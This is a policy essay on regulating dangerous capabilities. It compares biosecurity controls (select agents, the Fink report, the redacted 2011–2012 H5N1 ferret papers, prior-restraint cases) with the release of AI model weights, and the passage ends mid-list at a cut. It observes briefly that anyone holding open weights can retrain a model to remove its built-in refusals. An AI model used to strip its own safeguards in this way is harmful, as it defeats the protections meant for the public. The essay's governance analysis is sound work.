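# Regulating dangerous capabilities without regulating researchers' speech: biosecurity rules and the release of AI models

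## Four things a rule can restrict: the artifact, the method, the person and the publication

Biosecurity is the set of laws, policies and professional customs that governments and scientists use to try to stop people from deliberately doing harm with living organisms or knowledge about them. Since 2001 the United States in particular has tried to extend it to ordinary civilian research. This is awkward because an experiment that alarms a security official may be the one a vaccine developer needs, and because researchers publish their results in scientific papers, which American courts are very reluctant to let a government suppress. Frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence systems, now raise a related problem. Some of them may help users do dangerous things, and a developer can release one as a file that anyone can copy. Biosecurity offers about twenty-five years of experience,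 much of it bad, in restricting a dangerous capability while scientists continue to discuss it.

Research of this kind is usually called dual use. In an older sense, which Boyd-Anderson still uses in *U.S. Creates Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, the term means research with both civilian and military applications. In the life sciences, the distinction is between legitimate use and misuse. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), where it meant that the same technologies could serve human betterment or bioterrorism. Under that definition, an army's vaccine programme is a legitimate use, and a civilian who spreads disease on purpose is a misuser.

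The Council's committee distinguished two dangers. Someone might steal a dangerous agent from a laboratory, or someone might use research results and techniques to make a new one. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that security concern is moving steadily from materials to information. But dividing the danger into materials and information is too coarse for writing rules, because it leaves out the work and the people who do it.

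### One laboratory, four controls

Suppose a university laboratory keeps a modified virus in a freezer. Its staff made the virus by following a protocol, a written series of steps. A researcher from abroad is visiting for a year, and the head of the laboratory has just submitted a paper about the work to a journal. A worried government can restrict the virus, the protocol, the visiting researcher or the paper.

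An *artifact control* restricts possessing, moving or using a thing, in this case the virus. A *method control* restricts doing certain work, whoever does it and whether or not anyone publishes. A *person control* restricts who may have access, based on a background check, nationality, employer or need. A *publication control* restricts communicating findings, and ranges from a request to leave out a few details to a legal ban.

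| Control | What it forbids here | What stays free | Who enforces it | Can anyone reverse a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Keeping or shipping the virus without authorisation | Writing and talking about it | Government inspectors, with criminal penalties behind them | Sometimes. Police can recover a stolen vial, but nobody can recall a virus that is spreading |
| Method | Carrying out the modification | Work on the unmodified virus; publishing results already in hand | Mostly the funder, through the grant; also institutional committees | In part. The work can stop, but the people who did it still know the result |
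| Person | Letting the visitor use the freezer or see the data | The same work by cleared colleagues | The employer, often after a government check | Access, yes. What the visitor has learned, no |
| Publication | Printing the paper, or its methods section | Holding the virus and continuing the work | Editors, if voluntary; otherwise officials and courts | No, once copies are out |

Artifact and method controls differ in whom they leave unregulated, though they are easy to confuse when a laboratory produces the artifact by using the method. The main American artifact control covers "select agents", pathogens and toxins on a legal list that only registered laboratories and cleared people may hold. It applies to a listed virus whether a scientist altered it or it came from infected chickens. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research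 and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that this programme covers only the possession, use and transfer of listed agents, and that federal policy otherwise leaves privately funded research mostly unregulated. A company using its own money could therefore lawfully run an experiment on an unlisted virus that a university could not run on a federal grant.

The protocol causes a different confusion because people both carry it out and write it down. A method control stops people from carrying it out. In July 2026 the White House banned federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is not meant to impede researchers who want to publish. That describes the rule fairly, but the ban also prevents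 every paper that the forbidden experiments would have produced, so a method control reduces what people learn even when it leaves speech alone.

Now suppose the head of the laboratory explains the protocol to the visitor over lunch. Nothing has left the freezer and nobody has published anything, yet export law may treat the conversation as a "deemed export", a release of controlled technology to the visitor's home country. Under a person control, whether the conversation is lawful depends on who is listening, whereas a publication control restricts what the speaker may say to anyone. Real policies mix the types. OSTP's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), the text of the July funding ban, also bars federal funding for research by "foreign entities of concern", which is a person control inside a method control.

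A funder can apply a method control before there is any finding to protect, whereas a publication control usually comes with the paper, after colleagues have heard the results at conferences. Lewis and colleagues point out that a late attempt at secrecy can backfire, because a public quarrel over whether to publish something draws attention to it and shows people with bad intentions which approaches experts find frightening.

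### Two borderline cases: DNA sequences and model weights

A DNA sequence is a string of letters that can be emailed or printed in a journal. Companies make DNA to order from such strings, so a person with the text, the money and enough skill may be able to obtain the physical artifact it describes. A rule about sequences can look like a publication control if it applies to sharing the text, or an artifact control if it applies to making the DNA.

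A case from 2013 shows the effects of restricting publication. Researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they published without depositing the sequence in a public database, because they believed no treatment existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, withholding the sequence kept it from possible poisoners, but also from most of the laboratories that might have developed a treatment. The secrecy also delayed the discovery of errors in the report. When other groups obtained samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

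A rule can instead leave the text of a genetic sequence unrestricted and control its conversion into physical DNA. In 2024 the US government issued a screening framework for synthetic DNA which, as the Congressional Research Service notes, set requirements for where federally funded researchers may obtain it. This is an artifact control. To the extent that it works, it does so because researchers get the DNA from a supplier, who can refuse an order.

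Model weights are the harder case. An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of numbers, called *weights*, which the developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, but the result is a file. The weights, together with the model's architecture (the plan for combining the numbers) and some code to run it, are the working model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes that file for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer can delete its own copy but cannot recall the others, and anyone who has the file can train the model further, including to remove the refusals the developer built in. With *hosted access*, the weights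 stay on the developer's servers. Users send questions and get answers, and the developer can filter the exchange, monitor it for misuse, or close an account.

So weights are an artifact in the sense that matters most for safety, because someone can run them to perform tasks that a paper could only describe. A developer can publish a detailed account of how it trained a model without releasing the weights, much as the laboratory can publish its paper without sharing what is in its freezer. But people can share weights through the same websites as text, at almost no cost per copy, and they don't have to go through anyone like the DNA supplier to use them. The closest equivalent is the hardware, since the largest models need expensive chips, but users can rent those chips, which also have many harmless uses. A ban on posting weights would therefore belong in two rows of the table, as a control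 on an artifact and as a control on publication. It is unsettled whether American law would treat the weights as speech.

### How dual use became a policy question

In February 2001, Australian researchers reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had made a far deadlier mousepox virus while looking for a way to limit mouse numbers without pesticides. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the modified strain killed all the ordinary mice exposed to it, including vaccinated ones, and 60% of mice from genetically resistant stock. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people feared that someone could apply the same idea to smallpox and defeat the vaccine.

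The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* recounts that the proposal went to a biosafety committee at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and to a government committee on genetic manipulation. The researchers told both committees that a virus lethal to the mice was possible but unlikely. According to Ron Jackson, one of the scientists, neither committee raised anything beyond routine containment. The laboratory was safe, which was what the committees were responsible for assessing.

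The decision to publish got more thought. Jackson and his colleague Ian Ramshaw consulted smallpox experts, who saw no reason to suppress the result. The head of CSIRO asked the Australian government, which found no breach of the treaty banning biological weapons and did not object. Jackson also observed that four earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. Lewis and colleagues add that the government was influenced by the risk that other researchers might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce. Some critics objected to publication because they thought the paper could only help an attacker. Another group at the same institution objected to the experiment itself, because they thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have done the work at all.

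Harris, Acton and Lin suggest in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the paper might have remained a dispute among specialists without the terrorist attacks on the United States seven months later. Letters containing anthrax followed, infecting twenty-two people and killing five. In 2001 and 2002, Congress introduced criminal penalties for unauthorised possession of dangerous agents and a duty to register them. These laws covered materials and the people who handle them, but did not address the mousepox research, in which nobody had stolen anything and everyone involved had permission.

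The National Research Council's report took up that gap. It is generally known as the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The committee found that no body anywhere had the authority or the responsibility to examine a proposed experiment for its potential for misuse before it began. It named seven "experiments of concern", those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
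- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- change the range of hosts it can infect;
- help it evade diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

For these, the committee proposed a method control that relied on existing bodies. Institutional biosafety committees, about 400 of which were then registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), would do the first review. They would refer difficult cases to a national advisory committee on recombinant DNA, and the NIH director might make the final decision. The committee wanted review at this stage because so much information gets out informally before a manuscript exists.

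For publication, by contrast, the committee wanted voluntary self-governance by scientists and journals, with no formal regulation. Its reasons were partly principled, because other scientists cannot check a paper that omits its methods, and partly practical, because any scheme would have to satisfy journals all over the world. It was equally doubtful about some controls on people. The committee observed that high schools teach enough microbiology to grow worrying organisms, so trying to identify or control everyone with that knowledge was impractical. It also conceded that its whole scheme of American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar.

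The government took up the committee's proposal for an advisory board much faster than its proposal for reviewing experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) on 4 March 2004 (HHS 2004), and the board first met on 30 June 2005 (NSABB 2005). HHS's *NSABB Charter* gave the board the task of providing "advice, guidance, and leadership" but no power to issue orders. Miller, in *New US board for biosecurity*, described the approach as voluntary, with guidelines instead of penalties. In January 2012, Georgetown University professors Kraemer and Gostin, in *Balancing scientific freedom and national security* (2012), still listed the review of experiments among the report's vital recommendations that nobody had carried out. For a decade, criminal law had protected pathogen samples in the United States, while little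 more than advice covered experiments and papers.

### Classified or unrestricted: the 1985 directive

The Fink committee based its caution about publication on a Cold War document. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring technology from US universities. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that much technology had leaked, but that open scientific communication had contributed little. President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, in contrast to proprietary research and industrial development. The products of federally funded fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where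 national security requires control, agencies are to use classification, and each is to decide whether to classify the research before it awards the grant.

This means the government must either classify a finding, with all the rules about clearance and storage that follow, or let scientists publish it. The Fink committee endorsed the principle and warned against a third category, "sensitive but unclassified", because it thought the vague label would scare good scientists away from biodefence. It judged that danger "at present significantly greater" than the danger from inadvertent publication, though later discoveries could change that comparison. Later officials still held to the directive. A Pentagon memo reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2010) called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" when national security demands control.

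The directive protects less than its admirers sometimes imply. It exempts restrictions that Congress has enacted, which leaves room for export controls and the select agent rules. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticized early on a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive is also executive policy, which a president can change, and it covers only federally funded fundamental research at universities, colleges and laboratories. A company that trains a frontier model with its own money and keeps the weights as a trade secret falls outside it for both reasons.

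The directive's hardest test in biology came in December 2011, when the government's own advisers, the NSABB, recommended that two journals withhold key methods from papers on H5N1 bird flu but that people with a legitimate need still be able to get them. Michael Tu, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, pointed out at the time that this arrangement was neither publication nor classification, and that the directive did not provide for it.

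## Restricting publication: the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that occasionally infects people. By early 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) put the death rate among confirmed human cases at about 59%. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that this figure leaves out people who caught the virus but never saw a doctor. The virus rarely spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily. Two research groups tried to find out using ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu experiments. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they wanted to identify genetic markers of spread between mammals, which health agencies could then look for in samples from birds and patients.

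Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo, made a hybrid with one gene from H5N1 and seven from the strain that caused the 2009 flu pandemic, described in *Experimental adaptation of an influenza H5 HA confers respiratory droplet transmission* (2012). Both viruses spread between ferrets through the air. In Fouchier's main test, the virus reached three of four healthy ferrets caged near infected ones, and his group concluded that as few as five mutations might be enough for airborne spread. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1* (2012) reports that his virus seemed to spread less efficiently than the 2009 pandemic strain.

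Kawaoka's virus killed none of the ferrets. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air became lethargic and lost their appetite, but survived. Six others that received very high doses of it into the windpipe were dead or dying within three days.

For months, however, almost everyone following the story believed that Fouchier's virus also killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Sandman (2012), in *Science versus Spin*, traces how this happened. Fouchier told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that his virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and *New Scientist* reported that it killed the ferrets it spread to. In November he told a reporter that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He did not publicly correct the reports of deaths from airborne infection until the end of February 2012, after the US government had asked two journals to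 censor his paper and Kawaoka's.

### From the December request to full publication

Both groups had NIH funding, and in 2011 they submitted their papers to *Science* (Fouchier) and *Nature* (Kawaoka). Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the NSABB, recounts in *H5N1* (2014) that the manuscripts reached the White House's national security staff, who referred their concerns to the health department, HHS, which asked the board for advice. The board's chair, Paul Keim, told Scientific American (*Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*) that it had reviewed only six papers since its creation. For two of them, on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus, it had merely asked the authors to explain the benefits to public health. HHS had once asked another journal not to publish a paper about botulinum toxin in the milk supply, but the journal published it anyway.

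On 20 December 2011 HHS announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. HHS endorsed this advice, described it as non-binding, and said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need, according to official statements reproduced in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Board members later called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. It covered Kawaoka's paper even though, as the BBC's *Bird flu 'censorship' decision* pointed out, his virus was not highly pathogenic.

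Nobody in this chain could order the journals to comply, so editors mattered a great deal, but few had prepared for the role. Holtcamp cites a survey in which only 7.7% of 155 life sciences journals had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. *Science* and *Nature* both made their agreement conditional. Zimmer, a science writer, quotes a statement from *Science* saying its response would depend heavily on a "written, transparent plan" for supplying the omitted information to responsible scientists who asked for it. The researchers reluctantly went along. Sandman observes that they could have posted the papers online themselves under American law, but that doing so after a leading journal had withdrawn its acceptance at the government's request could have damaged their careers.

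On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also restricted the research itself, announcing a voluntary 60-day halt to work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the halt also covered experiments with live viruses already able to spread between ferrets. Keim had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, as CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports, and NIH said that federal agencies would observe it too. The halt restricted research methods without legal force, and it outlasted the dispute over the papers. In the autumn of 2012 leading flu researchers argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that some countries had settled the safety conditions and that scientists with approval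 there should resume work. The signatories ended the halt in January 2013, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025).

WHO held a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. According to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, its 22 participants were mainly flu researchers. They read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers and that full disclosure was preferable for public health. They also wanted publication to wait for a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the research to the public. The American government and Keim disagreed with the conclusion on redaction.

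Less than two weeks later, at a public panel in Washington, Fouchier said that none of the ferrets infected through the air had become severely ill and that the virus spread poorly. He blamed the press for the contrary impression. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the NSABB, said that the board had understood the manuscript differently: "We were led to believe by the paper that aerosol transmission is also lethal." Erasmus later said that the revised paper explained the virus's properties more clearly but that the methods and results were unchanged. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the original manuscript remains confidential.

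The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. New, unpublished evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the field also made the mutations look more useful for surveillance to them, and they worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information. Fouchier's paper was still to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to make a highly pathogenic virus that could spread through the air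 between ferrets.

The six dissenters judged the same manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". Fouchier's altered virus seemed to them as pathogenic as the natural strain it came from. They also doubted the benefits, arguing that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory and that too much attention to the published mutations could distract from more important ones.

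One dissenter, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, accused NIH officials of designing the meeting to produce that result. CIDRAP News, which his own research centre publishes, reported on his leaked letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). Osterholm complained that the experts who told the board how hard the experiments would be to repeat did the same kind of research and had a stake in the decision. He wrote that nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had spoken, and that the classified security briefing had not covered rogue or careless scientists repeating the experiments or eco-terrorists releasing such a virus among pigs. Amy Patterson of NIH replied in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) that the agenda was not meant to produce any particular outcome. She said Osterholm had received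 it in advance without commenting, that officials responsible for H5N1 surveillance and control had attended, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. Readers cannot judge the dispute over the briefing because it is secret. The complaint about expertise is harder to dismiss, because the people best able to say how difficult an experiment is are often people who do similar ones.

On 20 April the government accepted the board's advice. Collins (2012) explained in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that the information had clear value for pandemic preparedness and had to reach the people who could use it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June, with the experimental details included.

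### Testing the argument for redaction

The December recommendation depended on four claims:

- the details would give someone an ability to do harm that they would otherwise lack;
- journals and governments could keep the details from that person;
- scientists and health officials who needed them would still get them;
- whatever science lost by the omission would matter less than the harm avoided.

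The board and the participants in the WHO meeting nearly contradicted each other on whether the papers would help someone do harm. In December the board feared that the details would let others build a virus that spread between mammals. The WHO participants observed that the methods were already widely used and that a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, told Zimmer that the findings enabled nothing "except more experiments", because nobody could infer from ferrets how the mutations would affect spread among people.

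But if any competent flu laboratory could work out the missing details, redaction would have hindered those laboratories very little. It would mainly have hindered less skilled people, and only if they could have used the details at all. Osterholm thought the board had heard no disinterested advice on whether they could.

Fouchier's clarification does not fully explain the board's reversal either. In December the board had wanted to redact Kawaoka's paper despite knowing that his virus was mild, but in March even the dissenters treated its mildness as a reason for less concern. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that Kawaoka thought the board had come to appreciate how few changes a circulating virus would need. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that the members had found they "couldn't make redaction work".

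Besides enabling deliberate misuse, the papers could lead to laboratory accidents. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes accidents as a secondary concern for the board at first, but they featured heavily in the objections when Fouchier's paper appeared. Eric Toner, of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, said that publication would encourage more laboratories to do the research, making an escape more likely. Osterholm imagined a vaccine company in a developing country working with such a virus and losing control of it. Leaving out the methods might have limited the number of laboratories doing the research for a while. A rule about which laboratories may do the work addresses the danger of an escape more directly, and it still applies after the methods are public.

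Fouchier had described the work in Malta three months before the board's recommendation, and many flu researchers had already seen the papers, according to Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University. Ebright thought the experiments should never have received funding, but he saw little to gain from restricting the papers. He told Butler and Ledford that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," and he expected the remaining details to leak.

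Fouchier's laboratory was also in the Netherlands, where American classification had no force and the Dutch government was conducting a review under its own export law. The board had learned of other H5N1 transmission research nearing publication, and at the March meeting Fouchier described another result that was not in his manuscript. Redacting two papers might have gained some time, but it could not have suppressed the whole line of research. It also would not have hidden the basic discovery, because the board wanted the journals to announce that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals.

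The claim that legitimate users would still get the details failed most plainly. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario and warned about five years earlier that the government would need a system for giving such information to a limited set of vetted users. He told Scientific American that they had notified the NSABB, to no effect. Keim thought that working out the distribution was "not our job" and might fall to HHS. So when HHS promised a secure channel in December 2011, no such system was ready.

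The WHO participants listed the questions that would have to be settled: who would qualify for access, which organisation would govern it, how to send the material safely, and whether recipients could keep it confidential. The people who needed the material worked in public health agencies, animal health services and research laboratories in many countries, under different national laws. Any scheme would also require international agreement on security and liability. Participants thought such a scheme might be useful one day, but saw no prospect of setting one up very soon.

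Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and share in the resulting benefits. Ten days after the redaction request, WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine this framework. Fouchier had started from a virus collected in Indonesia, and a vetting system run from Washington could have left Indonesian health officials asking Americans for permission to read about research on it. Patterson similarly wrote that removing details risked making the United States look as if it were keeping vital information from the regions most exposed to H5N1.

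Limiting distribution hampered the people reviewing the papers. Openly shared research is exempt from export controls, but these manuscripts lost the exemption once their authors agreed to restrict them. WRVO (2012) reports that international experts at the March meeting needed American and Dutch licences to read paper copies, which they then had to give back. Berns said that no agency was willing to run a channel for limited distribution. Osterholm still thought officials had given up too easily. Three months was too short to show that the idea could never work, and the whole board, including the dissenters, urged the government to develop a channel for future cases.

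### What surveillance did with the mutations

The remaining claim, about the loss to science, can now be checked against more than a decade of evidence. The majority in March expected the published mutations to help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain, but Toner called the findings "only modestly useful" for surveillance, partly because researchers already knew that many of the mutations were worrying.

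Laboratories have made some use of this information. *Back to the Future*, a 2018 review, says that WHO's flu surveillance network draws on such experiments for rapid risk assessments when a potential pandemic virus turns up in animals or crosses into people. In Egypt, for example, human H5N1 infections rose sharply in 2014 and 2015, and viruses there carried several features that researchers associated with adaptation to mammals. These developments prompted the tests described in *Risk assessment of recent Egyptian H5N1 influenza viruses*. Three of nine viruses spread through the air between ferrets at first, but three further experiments failed to reproduce the result. A team that included Fouchier looked for markers of adaptation in a related bird flu virus from a human patient (Herfst, Mok and colleagues, 2018, *Human Clade 2.3.4.4 A/H5N6 Influenza Virus Lacks Mammalian Adaptation Markers*).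 They found none, and the virus did not spread through the air between ferrets.

In the Egyptian case, the markers helped scientists decide which viruses to test. That is useful, but less so than early warning of a pandemic, and only part of the benefit came from the two papers because some of the markers were known beforehand. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, concluded that the promised benefits had "yet to materialize" while the risks remained.

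More recent assessments still depend on infecting ferrets with the virus itself. In 2024 *Risk assessment of a highly pathogenic H5N1 influenza virus from mink* reported that a naturally occurring H5N1 virus had infected two of four ferrets through the air in one experiment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran similar tests on H5N5, another bird flu, after a person in Washington State became its first known human case. *Risk assessment of avian influenza A(H5N5) virus from the first human case* (Pulit-Penaloza, Belser and colleagues, 2026) reported no airborne transmission. The mink result supports Fouchier and Kawaoka's main scientific point, that H5N1 can acquire some ability to spread through the air in nature. But the December recommendation would have let the journals publish that point, and health officials could have acted on it without knowing the particular mutations.

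On this evidence, redaction would probably have harmed surveillance less than the majority feared. But there was another reason to publish. Racaniello argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the research, made much the same case when Fouchier's paper appeared. A vetted channel serves people whom officials can identify in advance, so it would tend to miss these newcomers, and the experiments lost as a result would be hard to count.

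### Why the review came so late

By the time the NSABB saw the manuscripts, NIH had paid for the research, both laboratories had finished it, and Fouchier had presented his results at a conference. Laura Kahn, a security expert at Princeton, told Scientific American that the time to act was when the researchers applied for funding. Steinbruner was harsher, calling the board "a way of pretending there is some kind of oversight when there isn't". The board could evaluate a project only when HHS asked, so it could not have stepped in at the funding stage on its own initiative.

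The mousepox researchers had thought a lethal virus unlikely, so their reviewers had some excuse for missing the danger. The danger of the H5N1 work was much easier to foresee, because both groups were looking for changes that would help the virus spread between mammals. Ehrlich, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, points out that from early on the work clearly fell within the Fink report's seven categories of experiment. The NSABB had proposed a review framework in 2007 and, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, was still waiting for an official response when the H5N1 papers arrived. The government issued a policy for reviewing such research on 29 March 2012, during the meeting at which the board reversed itself. Epstein judges that the policy would have caught both studies at the proposal stage.

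Earlier review would not have settled whether the experiments were worth doing. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist on the board, thought they were not, because he believed scientists already knew enough to pursue a broadly protective vaccine. Osterholm supported such research but wanted it confined to fewer laboratories, with the details shared only with people who needed them. A decision on the proposals could have put either view into practice, but by December 2011 the board could only advise on how much of the finished work to publish.

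Ehrlich concluded in 2014 that the NSABB had not been a good model and proposed replacing it with an independent presidential commission. The commission would have its own staff and budget, could take up cases on its own initiative, and would limit the funding agency's role in discussions of research it had funded. It would also advise journal editors, who she thought had ended up deciding by default what was published. She left open who would make the final decisions and how they would be enforced.

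## When the law lets a government stop a scientific publication

If Ehrlich's proposed commission had tried to order journals not to print papers, American courts would probably have stopped it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech or of the press. Courts are most suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before anyone hears it. Punishing a speaker afterwards also discourages speech, but by then the public has heard it. A jury can also judge what the speaker actually said, while a court considering a prior restraint has only a prediction of harm.

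Officials worried about a forthcoming paper can try to ban it, but they can also ask the journal to hold it back, classify the research, write a condition into the grant, or prosecute someone after the paper appears. American courts tolerate requests and most classification, are hostile to bans, and have left much unsettled about grant conditions and punishment after publication.

### The Pentagon Papers test

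In June 1971 the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing further parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in a short opinion, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The majority held that any system of prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and that the government had not overcome it.

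Each justice also wrote separately, so the test that lawyers now quote comes from individual opinions. Justice Brennan wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice White, asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Stewart voted for the newspapers even though he was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents.

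Brennan's example of the ship comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Court said that a government at war could stop a newspaper from printing sailing dates. A submarine captain could act on a sailing date without needing anything else. Someone who reads the methods section of a virology paper still needs a laboratory, the skill to repeat the work and a wish to kill people, and the virus then has to behave in humans as it did in ferrets. Although the NSABB's dissenters had called Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling", which sounds like the legal test, a government lawyer would have had to prove every step between enabling a person to do harm and causing that harm.

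White was also reluctant to approve an injunction (a court order forbidding publication) when Congress had passed no law authorising one. He warned the newspapers that they could still be prosecuted after publishing, even though they had won the case.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government did win an order against a technical article. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Department of Energy a manuscript by Howard Morland to check its accuracy. Morland described how a hydrogen bomb works, including three design concepts that the government regarded as the essential secret. He believed that citizens needed this information to form opinions about nuclear weapons. The department answered that a significant portion of the article was "restricted data", a category in the Atomic Energy Act that covers all data on the design of atomic weapons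 unless officials have declassified it. The department offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the whole case. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner, and he saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which he considered history, some of it twenty years old, that threatened little beyond embarrassment if released. The Atomic Energy Act also gave him the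 statutory authority that Justice White had found missing in the Pentagon Papers case.

Warren relied most on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, someone could later correct the mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This is hard to reconcile with the test he said he was applying. Stewart had required sure and immediate damage, but Warren accepted the possibility that some country might shorten a weapons programme.

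The Federation of American Scientists urged both sides to settle out of court. It told the judge that recombinant DNA, then a new technology, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising policy questions that people badly needed to discuss. Warren offered to appoint five mediators, but his last-minute plea failed, according to the news report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

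The magazine's lawyers then learned that two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for several years because someone had declassified them by mistake. The government conceded that one of them revealed all three concepts, but in June, in a second opinion also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren kept the injunction. He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that recent newspaper and magazine accounts were too speculative to count.

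In September another local newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen that disclosed the key principles. The next day the government gave up its effort to suppress Morland's article. It also dropped a restraining order against the student newspaper at Berkeley, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Energy officials seemed more interested in finding out who had leaked classified information than in prosecuting the *Press Connection*, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from that week.

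The ruling is a weak precedent for biology. It came from one trial judge, on a preliminary motion, and the government abandoned the case before a higher court could decide whether he was right. Congress has never passed an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for pathogens. Warren wrote that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute, but White's opinion weighs against that view. The order also failed in practice, because it bound the magazine but could not stop others from working out or repeating the same ideas.

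### Licensing papers in advance

A government could try to avoid emergencies like this by requiring scientists to submit certain papers for approval. That would be a licensing system for speech, and the rules for such systems come from film censorship. A Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him for not asking. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) reversed the conviction and held that a censorship scheme needs three safeguards:

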